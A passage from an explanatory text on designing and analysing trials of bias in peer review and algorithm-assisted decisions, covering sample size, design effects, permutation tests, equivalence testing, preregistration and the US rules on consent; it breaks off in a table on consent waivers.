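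The double wedge needs a lot of people. It has twice as many schedules as periods, so a trial with ten periods must divide its doctors among twenty schedules. Wang and Baiocchi simulated trials in which people increasingly followed an algorithm whether or not it was right. They compared how far each design's estimate of the average global effect typically fell from the truth, counting both systematic error and chance. The double wedge did better than randomising each decision only with at least about 175 people if the habit grew strongly, 833 if it grew moderately and 3,678 if it grew weakly. The median trial in their review had 89. A trial of that size that only needs the global effect could therefore be better off randomising decisions, despite the systematic error. It could also randomise people to "always" or "never", which uses everybody for that one comparison.

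Most researchers have not faced this choice because they have not looked for changes over time. Only 51 of the 274 trials measured how the algorithm's effect changed with repeated exposure or whether it lasted after the algorithm was removed. That count is approximate because Wang and Baiocchi used an AI tool to find and screen the papers and extract information from them. One of them checked the extracted information and, for repeated exposure, corrected 36 of the tool's answers, 22 of them from "no" to "yes". Still, people used an algorithm more than once in all 274 trials, so the researchers could have tested in each one whether the last case differed from the first.

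## Setting the sample size and reading a null result

Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant anchoring among 108 reviewers, and John and colleagues found no significant effect of conflict of interest declarations on reviewers' main rating in a trial of 1,480 manuscripts. The second null result is more informative because its confidence interval excludes any average difference large enough to matter to the journal's editors, whereas the interval in the first trial includes both perfect revision and no revision at all, as the calculations below show.

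### The smallest effect a trial can detect

Suppose that two groups of n evaluators each judge one case, and that the variances of the scores in the groups are v₁ and v₂. The standard error of the difference between the group averages is

standard error = √(v₁/n + v₂/n).

In the usual two-sided test, researchers call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, chance would push the estimate below the line in half of all trials. For the estimate to clear the line 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

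minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

A trial's power is its probability of detecting a given effect, here 80%. Researchers who care about an effect in only one direction can use a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and 2.8 with about 2.49.

If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and there are 50 evaluators in each group, the standard error of the difference between groups is 0.3 points and the minimum detectable effect is 0.84 points. With 200 evaluators in each group, the minimum detectable effect falls to 0.42 points. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, unless the scores are less spread out. Halving their standard deviation would also halve the minimum detectable effect.

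### How much reviewers disagree

The spread is wide in peer review. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (2025), by Tim Pleskac of Indiana University and three colleagues, reports a field experiment on 530 submissions to a conference of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, whose members study how people make such evaluations. Each submission went to at least three reviewers who could see the authors' names and at least three who could not.

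The two sets of reviews agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions. The conference had room for 108 talks, about a fifth of the submissions, so two random lists of that length would share about 20%. By a rough calculation, an overlap of 40% implies a correlation of about 0.43 between two averages of three reviews, and of only about 0.2 between two individual reviewers of the same submission. Some of the disagreement could come from seeing the names, but an earlier version, *Blinded versus unblinded review*, reports that each system was only moderately reliable even after averaging three or more reviewers.

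Hiding the names had smaller and less certain effects. Reviewers who saw them gave relatively higher ratings to submissions with more senior coauthors, and relatively lower ratings to submissions with Asian first authors than to those with White first authors. The study collected more than 3,000 reviews, but in a conventional analysis these differences between the two systems were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025), a news item from a scholarly publishing organisation, quotes Pleskac as saying that the biggest effect by far was "the variability between reviewers, whether or not they were anonymous".

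Boudreau argues that such disagreement can come from specialisation rather than random error. One expert may notice a weakness in the data and another a clever piece of theory, and both may be right. Honest disagreement increases the standard error just as much as carelessness does, so the required sample size is the same either way. Researchers can reduce the disagreement by recruiting from a single subfield, as Liu and colleagues recommend for future trials, but the result may then hold only for that subfield.

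Researchers can also show the same case to both groups. Uchida (2025) sent each of 657 conference papers to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who did not, so differences in quality between papers cancel out. But if two reviewers' scores correlate at only 0.2, this removes only a fifth of the variance, and the rest comes from the reviewers.

### Many judgements from few people

Asking each evaluator to judge many cases is an easy way to collect more scores, but the extra scores are less useful than they look. A harsh reviewer is harsh about most things, so her twenty-fifth score adds little to what the first twenty-four showed about her group.

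Let ρ be the share of the variance in scores that comes from evaluators' general harshness or generosity. It equals the correlation between two scores that the same person gives to different cases. (The 0.2 above was the correlation between two people's scores for the same case, which is a different quantity.) If each evaluator judges m cases and researchers randomise evaluators, the variance of the estimated effect is larger than it would be with independent scores by a factor called the design effect:

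design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If 40 evaluators judge 25 cases each and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8, so their 1,000 scores are equivalent to 1,000/5.8, or about 172, independent ones. Adding more cases would barely help, because 40 evaluators can't provide the equivalent of more than 40/0.2 = 200 independent scores, however many cases they judge.

Randomising cases within each evaluator works much better. Each person judges some cases with the anchor and some without it, so a harsh evaluator lowers both averages equally. Only the remaining 80% of the variance affects the comparison, so the 1,000 scores give the same precision as 1,000/0.8 = 1,250 independent ones.

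| Design, with ρ = 0.2 | Scores | Equivalent independent scores | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 evaluators, 25 cases each, randomising evaluators | 1,000 | 172 | 0.43 |
| 40 evaluators, 50 cases each, randomising evaluators | 2,000 | 185 | 0.41 |
| 80 evaluators, 25 cases each, randomising evaluators | 2,000 | 345 | 0.30 |
| 40 evaluators, 25 cases each, randomising cases within evaluators | 1,000 | 1,250 | 0.16 |

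The last row assumes that there is no spillover between cases and that the anchor affects all evaluators equally. If the effect varied between evaluators with a standard deviation of 0.3, the minimum detectable effect would rise from 0.16 to about 0.21, still half that of the first row. Spillover is the more serious worry because it can bias even a very precise estimate.

Some researchers instead standardise each reviewer's scores by subtracting her average and dividing by her standard deviation. This removes differences in harshness between reviewers, but in a trial that randomises reviewers it would also remove the effect being measured. If an anchor raised all of a reviewer's scores by one point, her standardised scores would not change.

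### Coarse scales and yes-or-no decisions

Rounding scores to whole numbers does little harm when opinions vary widely. It adds about 1/12, or 0.08, to the variance, which is small compared with the variances of 2 or more in the anchoring trial. A single reviewer may not be able to record a half-point improvement, but if the reviewers' unrounded scores differ enough to begin with, about half of them will move up by a full point, and the average will rise by about half a point.

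Scores at the ends of a scale are a bigger problem. Suppose a treatment would raise every score by 0.6 points, but a third are already at the maximum. The average then rises by only 0.4 points. If the spread stays the same, detecting this smaller effect takes (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25, times as many evaluators. Choosing cases that usually get middling scores avoids the problem.

Yes-or-no decisions contain even less information than scores. For an outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). The 1,700 or so manuscripts per group that the *Annals of Neurology* trial would have needed to tell acceptance rates of 9.5% and 12.5% apart come from the formula

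n = 2.8² × (0.095 × 0.905 + 0.125 × 0.875) / 0.03² ≈ 1,700.

With half of its 351 manuscripts in each group, the trial could reliably have detected only a fall from 12.5% to about 4%.

Using scores as the outcome would have required far fewer manuscripts. If editors accept every paper above a fixed score, and scores are normally distributed, the difference between acceptance rates of 12.5% and 9.5% corresponds to a shift of 0.16 standard deviations in the mean score, which about 610 manuscripts per group would be enough to detect. Researchers who care about acceptance can therefore use the score as the main outcome and estimate the effect on decisions from it, provided that editors follow the scores.

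### The permutation test and the Vargha-Delaney A

Averaging scores treats the step from 5 to 6 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. Liu and colleagues doubted that these steps were equal on their review form, where each score came with a verbal description, so they used a method that depends only on which of two scores is higher.

At the imaginary funder, for example, reviewers A and C saw the high score from the earlier panel and gave a 6 and a 9. Reviewers B and D saw the low one and gave a 5 and a 7.

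1. Compare each reviewer who saw the high score with each who saw the low one. Count 1 if the first reviewer's score is higher, ½ for a tie and 0 if it is lower. The 6 beats the 5 but not the 7, and the 9 beats both, so the total is 3. This total is the Mann-Whitney U.
2. Divide by the number of pairs. The result, 3/4 or 0.75, is the Vargha-Delaney A, the probability that Liu and colleagues used to compare their groups.
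3. Suppose the earlier panel's score had no effect on anyone. Each reviewer would then have given the same score whichever sheet the hat assigned, so the funder can work out U for all six possible draws. The totals are 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4.
4. Count the draws with a total at least as high as the real one. There are two out of six, so the one-sided p-value is 0.33.

This is a permutation test. It relies on the random assignment and does not require the scores to follow a normal distribution. It also shows when a trial is too small. With four reviewers, even the most favourable draw has a p-value of 1/6, so the trial can never produce a significant result.

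With 54 reviewers in each group, there are 2,916 pairs and too many possible draws to list, so Liu and colleagues used 100,000 random draws. After the correction, the control reviewers won the equivalent of 1,472 pairs on the overall score, which gives an A of 0.50. The p-values for the overall and evidence scores were both 0.61 because adjusting for two tests made them equal.

The averages can differ even when A is 0.50. Here the control average was 0.13 points higher, since a few very low scores can pull down an average without changing the result of many pairwise comparisons. The shuffling also has to match the way researchers assigned the treatment. If they randomised evaluators who each judged 25 cases, each evaluator's 25 scores have to move together. Shuffling scores individually would ignore the design effect and make the p-value far too small.

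### What the anchoring trial could have found

Before the correction, reviewers who had seen the frozen figure gave overall scores that averaged 0.52 points below the control group's. If anchoring had been total and nobody had changed a score, that gap would have remained, so 0.52 points was effectively the largest effect the trial could have found.

Liu and colleagues report a variance of 2.00 for the control group's overall scores and 2.53 for the revised ones. The standard error is √((2.00 + 2.53)/54) = 0.29, so the minimum detectable effect in a one-sided test is 2.49 × 0.29, or about 0.72 points. This assumes a comparison of averages, but the permutation test should have had broadly similar power. Even total anchoring would have produced an effect too small for the trial to detect reliably.

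| Share of the initial error left uncorrected | Shortfall in the overall score | Chance of detecting it with 54 reviewers per group | Reviewers per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 56% | 105 |
| Half | 0.26 | 23% | 420 |
| A quarter | 0.13 | 12% | 1,670 |

A significant result would have been misleading too. To be significant, the difference between the averages would have had to be at least 1.645 × 0.29, or 0.48 points, which is 92% of the initial error. So if reviewers had left half of the error uncorrected and the result had been significant, they would have appeared to correct almost none of it.

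Liu and colleagues had planned for at least 100 participants, which they estimated would be enough to detect a difference of 0.25 points. They based this estimate on scores from the ICLR 2022 conference, where the average variance between reviewers of the same paper was only 1.53. They say their own scores probably varied more because the conference scores dated from after the rebuttals, when reviewers had read one another's opinions, and because the study's own participants came from many subfields with different standards.

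However, the extra variance cannot be the main problem. With a variance of 1.53 in both groups, the standard formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.62 points for 100 people, and detecting an effect of 0.25 points would take about 300 people in each group. Liu and colleagues used a simulation that drew the variances from individual papers, so the two calculations are not quite comparable, but that difference seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

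The uncorrected share for the overall score, about 0.25, is uncertain mostly because of its denominator, the initial gap between the groups. Reviewers raised their scores by 0.39 points on average (95% confidence interval roughly 0.21 to 0.57), but the interval for the initial gap, which is how far they should have raised them, runs from about −0.06 to 1.10. Reviewers corrected the whole error if the frozen figure lowered scores by 0.39 points, but left almost two thirds of it in place if the figure lowered them by 1.10.

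The score for the evidence is more informative because the frozen figure affected it more strongly. Its uncorrected share was about −0.08, which means the revisions slightly overcorrected. If nobody had revised, A would have stayed at 0.64. It fell to 0.49, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.59, which excludes 0.64.

But 0.64 is an estimate, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.73, and a true value between 0.54 and 0.59 would fit both results. Even if 0.64 were exact, an A of 0.59 would leave about two thirds of the initial difference in place. The fall in A shows that reviewers changed their scores, but not whether they changed them enough. They may well have changed this score enough, but the trial is also compatible with a good deal of anchoring.

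Results for subgroups are weaker still. Liu and colleagues found that the 41 more confident reviewers in each group gave the same average score, 6.00, after the correction. Among the less confident reviewers, the average was 5.62 for revised scores and 6.15 for the control group. This might mean that unsure reviewers are more prone to anchoring, but there were only 13 of them in each group. If their scores varied as much as everyone else's, the minimum detectable effect was about 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues rightly treat the difference as an idea for future research.

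### Nulls among selected cases

In Pleskac and colleagues' study, among the submissions accepted as talks, reviewers' ratings did not predict how good the audience's judges thought the talk was. This null result is easy to overinterpret, and it does not show that the ratings were worthless.

With 108 talks, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation was about 0.27 or larger. Selection also weakens correlations, because the accepted talks all have similar ratings. If ratings and talk quality had a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions, and the conference accepted the top fifth by rating, the correlation among accepted talks would be only about 0.15. A study of 108 talks would detect a correlation of that size about a third of the time. The ratings did predict which of all 530 submissions were eventually published, and selection could not have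 weakened that relationship because the comparison included rejected submissions.

The same problem affects any trial that measures an outcome only for successful applicants. A funder that tracks the results of only the grants it awarded will learn little about whether its reviewers could tell good proposals from bad ones.

### Showing that an effect is small

A non-significant difference is not evidence of equality by itself, since a tiny trial would produce one almost every time. In equivalence testing, researchers assume that the effect is large enough to matter, rather than zero, and check whether the data contradict that assumption.

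Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest effect they would care about. They then run two one-sided tests to check whether the effect is below the positive margin and whether it is above the negative margin. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, they can conclude that the effect lies between the margins. Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the margins gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

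If the margin is the editors' 0.4 points, the conflict of interest trial easily passes the equivalence test, because the 90% interval for the effect of a declaration runs from about −0.04 to 0.12 points.

Only one of the two tests matters in the anchoring trial, because overshooting the control group would not be anchoring. The one-sided upper limit for the shortfall in the overall score is 0.130 + 1.645 × 0.29, or about 0.61 points. The trial would therefore fail an equivalence test with any margin below 0.61 points, even one as large as the entire initial error.

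Confidence intervals allow readers to make this comparison even when researchers did not plan an equivalence test:

| Trial | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | What the interval excludes |
|---|---|---|
| John and colleagues: effect of a conflict declaration on ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) | Any average change near the 0.4 points that would matter to editors |
| Stelmakh and colleagues: effect on acceptance of asking the positive reviewer to open the discussion | −4 percentage points (−8 to 1) | A rise of more than about 1 point, the direction that herding predicts |
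| Liu and colleagues: shortfall in the revised overall score, from 1 to 10 | 0.13 (−0.44 to 0.70) | Only shortfalls larger than the initial error of 0.52 |
| *Annals of Neurology*: effect of early rejection by editors on acceptance | −3 percentage points (about −10 to 4) | Only a fall of more than about 10 points or a rise of more than about 4 |

The herding result is stronger evidence against a large effect than its p-value of 0.104 suggests. The estimate is in the opposite direction to the prediction, so even the end of the interval most favourable to herding allows only a small effect of the request.

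### Choosing the smallest effect worth detecting

Researchers should base both the margin in an equivalence test and the effect used to set the sample size on the decision at stake. Decision-makers can sometimes name a figure, as the editors of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* did. Otherwise, researchers can work out how many decisions a given shift would change.

Suppose a funder averages three reviewers' scores and supports the top 20% of proposals. The averages have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. An anchor that raises one reviewer's score by half a point raises the average by 0.17 points, which increases a typical applicant's chance of success from 20% to 26%. If the anchor affects all three reviewers, the chance rises to 41%. A funder that considers a six-percentage-point increase unfair should plan a trial large enough to detect a half-point effect on a reviewer's score. A funder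 that worries only about a doubling of the chance, and whose reviewers never see the same anchor, can run a much smaller trial.

Past research is a poor guide to the effect worth detecting, although it may help predict the effect a trial will find. The average anchoring effect in the literature, 0.825 standard deviations, would suggest that 23 evaluators per group are enough. If the true effect on professionals were half as large, a trial of that size would miss it more than 70% of the time.

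When the suspected anchor is the evaluator's own first judgement, the size of the initial error limits how large the anchoring effect can be, so researchers should measure that error in a pilot study before deciding how many people to recruit. Enlarging the error may work better than enlarging the sample. Liu and colleagues would have needed about 420 reviewers per group to detect a failure to correct half of a 0.52-point error. If they had used a figure misleading enough to lower the overall score by twice as much, about 105 per group would have been enough.

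## Registering the plan in advance

A margin of 0.4 points is a fair test only if researchers chose it before seeing that the confidence interval ends at 0.14. The same is true of the outcome, the statistical test and the rule for excluding participants. Preregistration means recording such choices, with a date, before seeing the data. This makes it harder for researchers to try several analyses and report the one that worked (p-hacking), or to present an afterthought as the original hypothesis. After the herding trial, for example, Stelmakh and colleagues thought of a reason why papers might do better when a harsh reviewer speaks first. If they had presented this as their prediction, a difference they rightly set aside would have looked like evidence for it.

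### Many chances to be wrong

Suppose that an anchor has no effect at all. A single test at the 5% level will still find one 5% of the time. With k independent tests, the chance that at least one is significant is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

A team might collect two scores from each reviewer, one for the paper overall and one for its evidence. It might analyse all the reviewers together, then the more confident half and the less confident half separately, and run each analysis with and without the tenth of reviewers who seemed inattentive. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 analyses. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46%. The real chance is lower, because the analyses use many of the same people. The last column roughly adjusts for this, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores.

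| What the team tries | Analyses | Chance of a false positive if independent | Rough chance given the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, all reviewers | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Both scores, all reviewers | 2 | 10% | 9% |
| Both scores, all reviewers and each half | 6 | 26% | 20% |
| The same, with and without inattentive reviewers | 12 | 46% | 25% |

A team can raise its chance of a false positive from one in twenty to one in four without cheating, because each of the twelve analyses is reasonable by itself. A team that finds nothing in the overall score may sincerely decide that the evidence score was the better measure all along.

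The same freedom can also hide a bias. Conference organisers who hope to show that their reviewers are unbiased can pick the noisiest outcome, or choose an equivalence margin just wide enough to contain the confidence interval.

### What the plan should settle

The table shows a possible plan for a larger version of Liu and colleagues' trial with the frozen figure. If scores varied as much as they did in that trial, ruling out a shortfall of 0.25 points would take about 450 reviewers per group.

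| Decision | Example | Risk if researchers leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Scores from reviewers who see only the correct paper | They compare revised scores with first scores, and count any movement as proof of open minds |
| Direction of effect | Revised scores fall short of the benchmark (one-sided test) | They choose the direction after seeing the result, which doubles the false-positive rate to 10% |
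| Primary outcome | The overall score | They report whichever score shows a difference |
| Unit of analysis | The reviewer | They treat many scores from one person as independent, which makes the p-value too small |
| People who guess the purpose | Keep them in the main analysis, then repeat it without them | They drop people whose scores are inconvenient |
| Non-compliance | Compare everyone as assigned, and report any adjustment for uptake second | They compare only those who cooperated |
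| Stopping rule | Stop at 450 reviewers per group, without testing earlier | They test after each fifth of the sample and stop when the result is significant, which raises the false-positive rate to about 14% |
| No meaningful effect | The upper confidence limit for the shortfall is below 0.25 points | They choose the margin to fit the result |

Liu and colleagues planned to exclude anyone who guessed, but only the experimental group went through the fake technical error, so its members had far more reason to become suspicious. Excluding them would have removed people from only one group, and the two groups would no longer have been comparable. The rule did no harm because nobody guessed, but it could in a future trial.

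### Short registrations, full plans and registered reports

Some registrations specify much less than this. Holm (2023) registered an anchoring experiment, *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, with the American Economic Association's registry on 10 May 2023, the day before it began. Participants say whether the average price of a night in a Rome hotel is higher or lower than a given number, which is low for some and high for others. They then either guess the average or draw the whole distribution of prices. A control group draws the distribution without seeing an anchor. The public entry gives a planned sample of 750 people, 150 in each of five groups, randomised individually.

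The primary outcomes are the mean and the spread. The entry lists two measures of spread, the variance and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which can give different results. If an anchor doubled every price a participant had in mind, the variance would quadruple while the coefficient of variation stayed the same. The public entry also predicts no direction and leaves the field for the minimum detectable effect blank. A separate analysis plan may settle these points, but that part of the record is not public. Holm updated the entry in July 2024, so readers need the original version to know which parts predate the data.

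A full pre-analysis plan describes the analysis closely enough for someone else to carry it out. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2026) wrote a 15-page plan for an experiment with US state officials who run savings programmes. The experiment tests whether a disappointing result discourages officials from running experiments. The officials first forecast the result of a real trial, in which telling employees about their co-workers' savings did not make them save more. One group then learns nothing further, a second sees the result, and a third sees the result and reads why it is reliable.

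The plan specifies two primary outcomes. One is the share of an imaginary $100,000 budget that officials would spend on new trials. The other is how they divide 100 lottery tickets between a free evaluation of one of their policies and a $1,000 donation to charity. The plan also contains the regression equations, the control variables and a rule for merging the second and third groups if their results do not differ significantly.

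Even this plan leaves some room for choice. The target is 100 to 300 responses, so the researchers could in principle stop collecting data once they liked the results. They treat the direction of both effects as an open question, yet their power calculation for the lottery tickets assumes a one-sided test. And if each group has only 50 people, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two groups are alike enough to merge.

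Under the *Registered Reports Guidelines*, reviewers assess the plan for a registered report before the study begins, and the journal can accept it in principle at that point. The researchers then follow the approved procedures exactly and submit the finished article for a second review. If the article passes quality checks and its interpretation of the findings is sensible, the journal publishes it whatever the results. This format would suit a trial of bias that might well find no effect. It would also have let Liu and colleagues' reviewers object that 54 people per group were too few while there was still time to recruit more.

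### What changed in the reviewer-anchoring trial

Liu and colleagues registered their question and design on AsPredicted, a streamlined registration service. They planned to compare the average overall scores of the two groups, and nothing else. As Liu and colleagues explain in their article, they departed from this in three ways:

- They replaced the difference in averages with the rank-based test.
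- They added the score for the paper's evidence as a second outcome.
- They tested whether the frozen figure had lowered reviewers' first scores, which was not in the plan.

The change of test makes little difference to the conclusion, since neither result is close to significance. The registered comparison, a gap of 0.13 points, has a one-sided p-value of 0.35, while the rank-based test gives 0.61 after adjustment for two outcomes. Liu and colleagues say they changed the test because the steps between scores may be unequal. That reason does not depend on the results, although readers cannot verify when the team thought of it. The change does make the revision look more complete, because a probability of 0.50 looks like perfect revision, whereas the averages suggest that a quarter of the initial error remained.

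The second outcome matters more because the reassuring part of the result comes largely from it. The frozen figure may barely have affected the overall score. Adding the outcome gave the researchers an extra chance to find anchoring, but they corrected for this, and a trial that finds nothing cannot have produced a false positive. It was sensible to measure the score that the figure was designed to change, but the plan should have included it.

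The most serious gap is that the validity checks were not registered, because a null result means little unless the treatment worked. The check for the overall score had a p-value of 0.058. Liu and colleagues describe this as significant at the 10% level, but they controlled false discoveries at the 5% level in the main tests. The plan set no threshold for the check, so we can't know which level they would have chosen. If it had been 5%, they would have had to call the registered test of anchoring uninformative.

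Readers can know all this only because the article lists the departures from the plan and links to the registration. Otherwise they would assume that the researchers had planned both outcomes and all the tests from the start.

Departures from the plan carry more risk when a trial reports an effect. Pleskac and colleagues disclose eight in *Single- vs. double-blind review*, the supplement to their conference experiment. They had not planned to analyse authors' race, because they expected too few people in each category. They added the analysis after the journal's reviewers suggested it, and merged the many answers into seven groups. The relatively lower ratings for Asian first authors therefore came from an unplanned analysis. The finding could still be true, but it needs confirming in a new trial more than the planned results do.

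### Does a plan prevent discoveries?

Many researchers object that plans discourage exploration. Trials are expensive, and it seems wasteful to ignore an unexpected pattern because nobody predicted it. Plans can also turn out to be mistaken. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, discuss a study of sleep among poor city-dwellers that had a 31-page plan. The researchers had planned to measure saving mainly by daily net savings, but participants withdrew large sums just before the study ended, so the measure no longer reflected how they usually saved. The researchers argued that deposits were a better guide than the measure they had planned to use.

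The usual reply is that a plan allows other analyses, as long as researchers label them. In a 2023 survey that Sarfati and Vilfort cite, 83% of experimental economists accepted transparent departures from a plan, though they disagreed about how far these could go. Registered reports can also include unregistered analyses, and PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Reviewers* has a section on them. Liu and colleagues labelled their comparison of junior and senior reviewers as exploratory. Senior reviewers' revised scores averaged 5.86 and their control scores 6.12, while the averages for junior reviewers were almost equal (5.96 and 6.00).

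Sarfati and Vilfort show that when a result is labelled as a departure from the plan, how much readers should discount it depends on why the researchers departed. If the reason was unrelated to the data, as with a new statistical method or an honest oversight, the ordinary estimate and confidence interval remain valid. If researchers report an extra result only because it is significant, both are misleading, because readers would not have seen the result otherwise.

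An unplanned result that is barely significant deserves far more suspicion than one that is clearly significant. Suppose an unplanned comparison shows an effect of 0.63 points with a standard error of 0.3, which is just significant. One way to correct this estimate is to find the true effect for which half of all significant estimates would be above 0.63 and half below. That effect is only about 0.05 points. The same correction would hardly change an estimate of 1.2 points with the same standard error, because an effect that large would nearly always be significant, so selecting only significant results would exclude very few estimates.

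This seems a good answer to the objection, provided that researchers are honest about their reasons. It helps less with the time it takes to write a detailed plan, which is a heavier burden on junior researchers and those without assistants. Researchers who expect to explore can also look for patterns in half of their data, then test the best one on the untouched half.

### When participants can find the plan

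A public registration can reveal to participants what a cover story is meant to hide. Reviewers are often researchers who know how to search registries. Holm's entry has "anchoring" in its title and describes both anchors. The registry published it six days after the experiment began, when the experiment had more than a year left to run. This is probably harmless in a survey about hotel prices, because participants have little reason to look up the entry. It would be riskier among computer scientists at nine universities, where one curious participant could tell a whole department.

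Researchers can avoid this with an embargoed registration. The registry dates and locks the plan immediately, so they cannot rewrite it after seeing the results. It keeps the plan private until an agreed date or until the researchers release it.

But secrecy removes some of the protection registration is supposed to give. A team could lodge three private plans, each with a different primary outcome, and later reveal only the one that worked. If the outcomes were independent, this would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to 14%. A team could also keep a plan private forever because the result was disappointing, so nobody would know the trial had taken place. An embargo with a fixed end date makes this harder, but it may expire before a slow trial has finished.

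It helps to give a copy of the plan to someone independent, such as the journal editor or the ethics committee, and for the registry to show publicly how many embargoed plans each researcher has. The public title can be vague without being false, such as "How reviewers assess a research paper". A registered report also keeps the plan confidential during the first review, but in a small field the plan's reviewers may be people the researchers hoped to recruit.

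### Does registration work?

The most detailed evidence comes from economics. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking or publication bias, but they found signs of less of both when researchers had also registered an analysis plan.

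An earlier draft, *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2022), drew its tests from 314 articles published between 2018 and 2021. P-hacking tends to leave too many results just above the threshold for significance and too few just below it. Among registered trials with results near the 5% threshold, the share that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower for those with a complete plan. The draft also estimates that journals were 1.38 times as likely to publish a significant result as a non-significant one when the trial had a plan, and 2.09 times as likely when it did not.

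Registration alone may have made no difference partly because much of it happened late. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if researchers had registered it before it ended. Only 29 articles met the stricter standard of registering before the trial began, but results just past the 5% threshold were overrepresented in those too. The benefit of a detailed plan is also less certain than it looks, because nobody randomly assigned researchers to write one, and people who write long plans may be more careful in other ways.

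Newer papers disagree about whether preregistered studies report smaller effects. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) cites work by van den Akker and colleagues, among others, as showing that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. But in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, a summary for a 2025 congress on peer review, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. They found no association between preregistration and either significance or effect size. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, averaging 960 participants compared with 537.

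Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, examined parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities, and found that only 16% of the results in studies from a dedicated registry were significant, compared with 46.6% in other studies from the same period. The field is a useful test of preregistration because anyone who doubts psychic powers should expect very few true positives. But the registry had received fewer than a hundred submissions, and the researchers who chose to use it may have been unusually rigorous.

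Psychologists often stray from their plans and reviewers seldom check, which may explain some of the disappointing results. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, cites a review of 459 registered psychology studies, of which 52% left out a registered hypothesis and 57% added a new one. It also cites a study of 201 preregistered articles in the PLOS journals, one of which published Liu and colleagues' trial. Only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the registration, and only 10% discussed how it related to the article. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool for comparing registrations with papers, which could make such checks less tedious.

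The philosopher Maziarz argues in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that the purpose of preregistration as a source of knowledge is still unclear after half a century of use. In trials of bias, it has at least one clear purpose, which is to let readers check the planned outcome and tell whether a p-value of 0.04 came from the researchers' only attempt or was the best of twelve. They can't do this if the registration is a short form that names no outcome, and a detailed plan doesn't help if nobody reads it.

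### What happened to anchoring

Anchoring has been through this kind of test, with very different results for two versions of the effect. In the Many Labs project, dozens of groups of participants repeated a set of well-known psychology experiments under a plan fixed in advance. The set included anchoring questions like Jacowitz and Kahneman's, which ask for a comparison with the anchor first. The effect replicated and was larger than in the original study. This does not settle whether Tversky and Kahneman explained it correctly, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in only one direction from an anchor.

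The effects of numbers that people merely happen to see have replicated much less well. In one well-known experiment, people predicted higher sales for a phone called the P97 than for one called the P17. A later round of Many Labs repeated the experiment with thousands of participants and found almost no difference. Other preregistered attempts to reproduce such effects have largely failed. The pooled experiments likewise found weaker effects for such numbers.

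It also casts doubt on the finding that judges fine Roadhouse 11,866 more than Roadhouse 58. Those judges also only saw a number in a name, and the p-value was 0.04. Judges may differ from the people who guessed phone sales, and 11,866 is a far more extreme number than 97. But the study should be preregistered and repeated, with the median fine as the only primary outcome, before anyone relies on its result.

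## Consent, deception and harm to third parties

Anyone who repeats the Roadhouse experiment will have to decide whether to tell the judges its purpose. Judges who know the purpose will take care to ignore the number in the bar's name, so the trial will show only how judges behave after a warning. If the researchers withhold the purpose, they use the judges' working time and put their reputations at risk without their consent. For example, a judge who fined Roadhouse 11,866 exactly $11,866 would probably be embarrassed if colleagues found out.

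People can consent to a study without knowing exactly what it tests. If the study asks judges to fine an imaginary bar, their consent would be enough only because no real business has to pay. In a field experiment, someone other than the judge pays the fine, and researchers rarely ask for that person's consent.

### What US rules require

Part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) sets the rules for research on people when US federal agencies conduct or support it. A reviewer counts as a human subject if researchers interact with her to collect information about her judgement. Researchers must normally tell her that the work is research, explain its purpose and risks, and make clear that she can refuse or stop without penalty. A committee called an institutional review board decides whether to approve the plan before the study starts.

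Researchers who want to hide a study's purpose have two main options. One is an exemption for brief, harmless studies of how adults behave. The examples in the Social Security Administration's copy of the rule include playing an online game, solving puzzles in noisy conditions and dividing a small sum of money with someone else. If the study involves deception, the exemption covers only people who agreed beforehand to be left unaware of its purpose or misled about it. SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from a committee that advises the US government on protecting research subjects, argues that a board's review would add little because the risk is low and the prior agreement respects people's autonomy.

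A trial of professional bias may not fit this exemption, which excludes treatments that participants are likely to find offensive or embarrassing. The other option is to ask the board to waive or alter the usual consent. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* lists four conditions from an older version of the rule. The current rule keeps them and adds one about identifiable personal data. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

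| Condition for a waiver | A trial that might meet it | A trial that might not |
|---|---|---|
| The risk to subjects is minimal | Researchers remove reviewers' names before anyone at the journal sees the results | The editor who chooses reviewers sees how each one performed |
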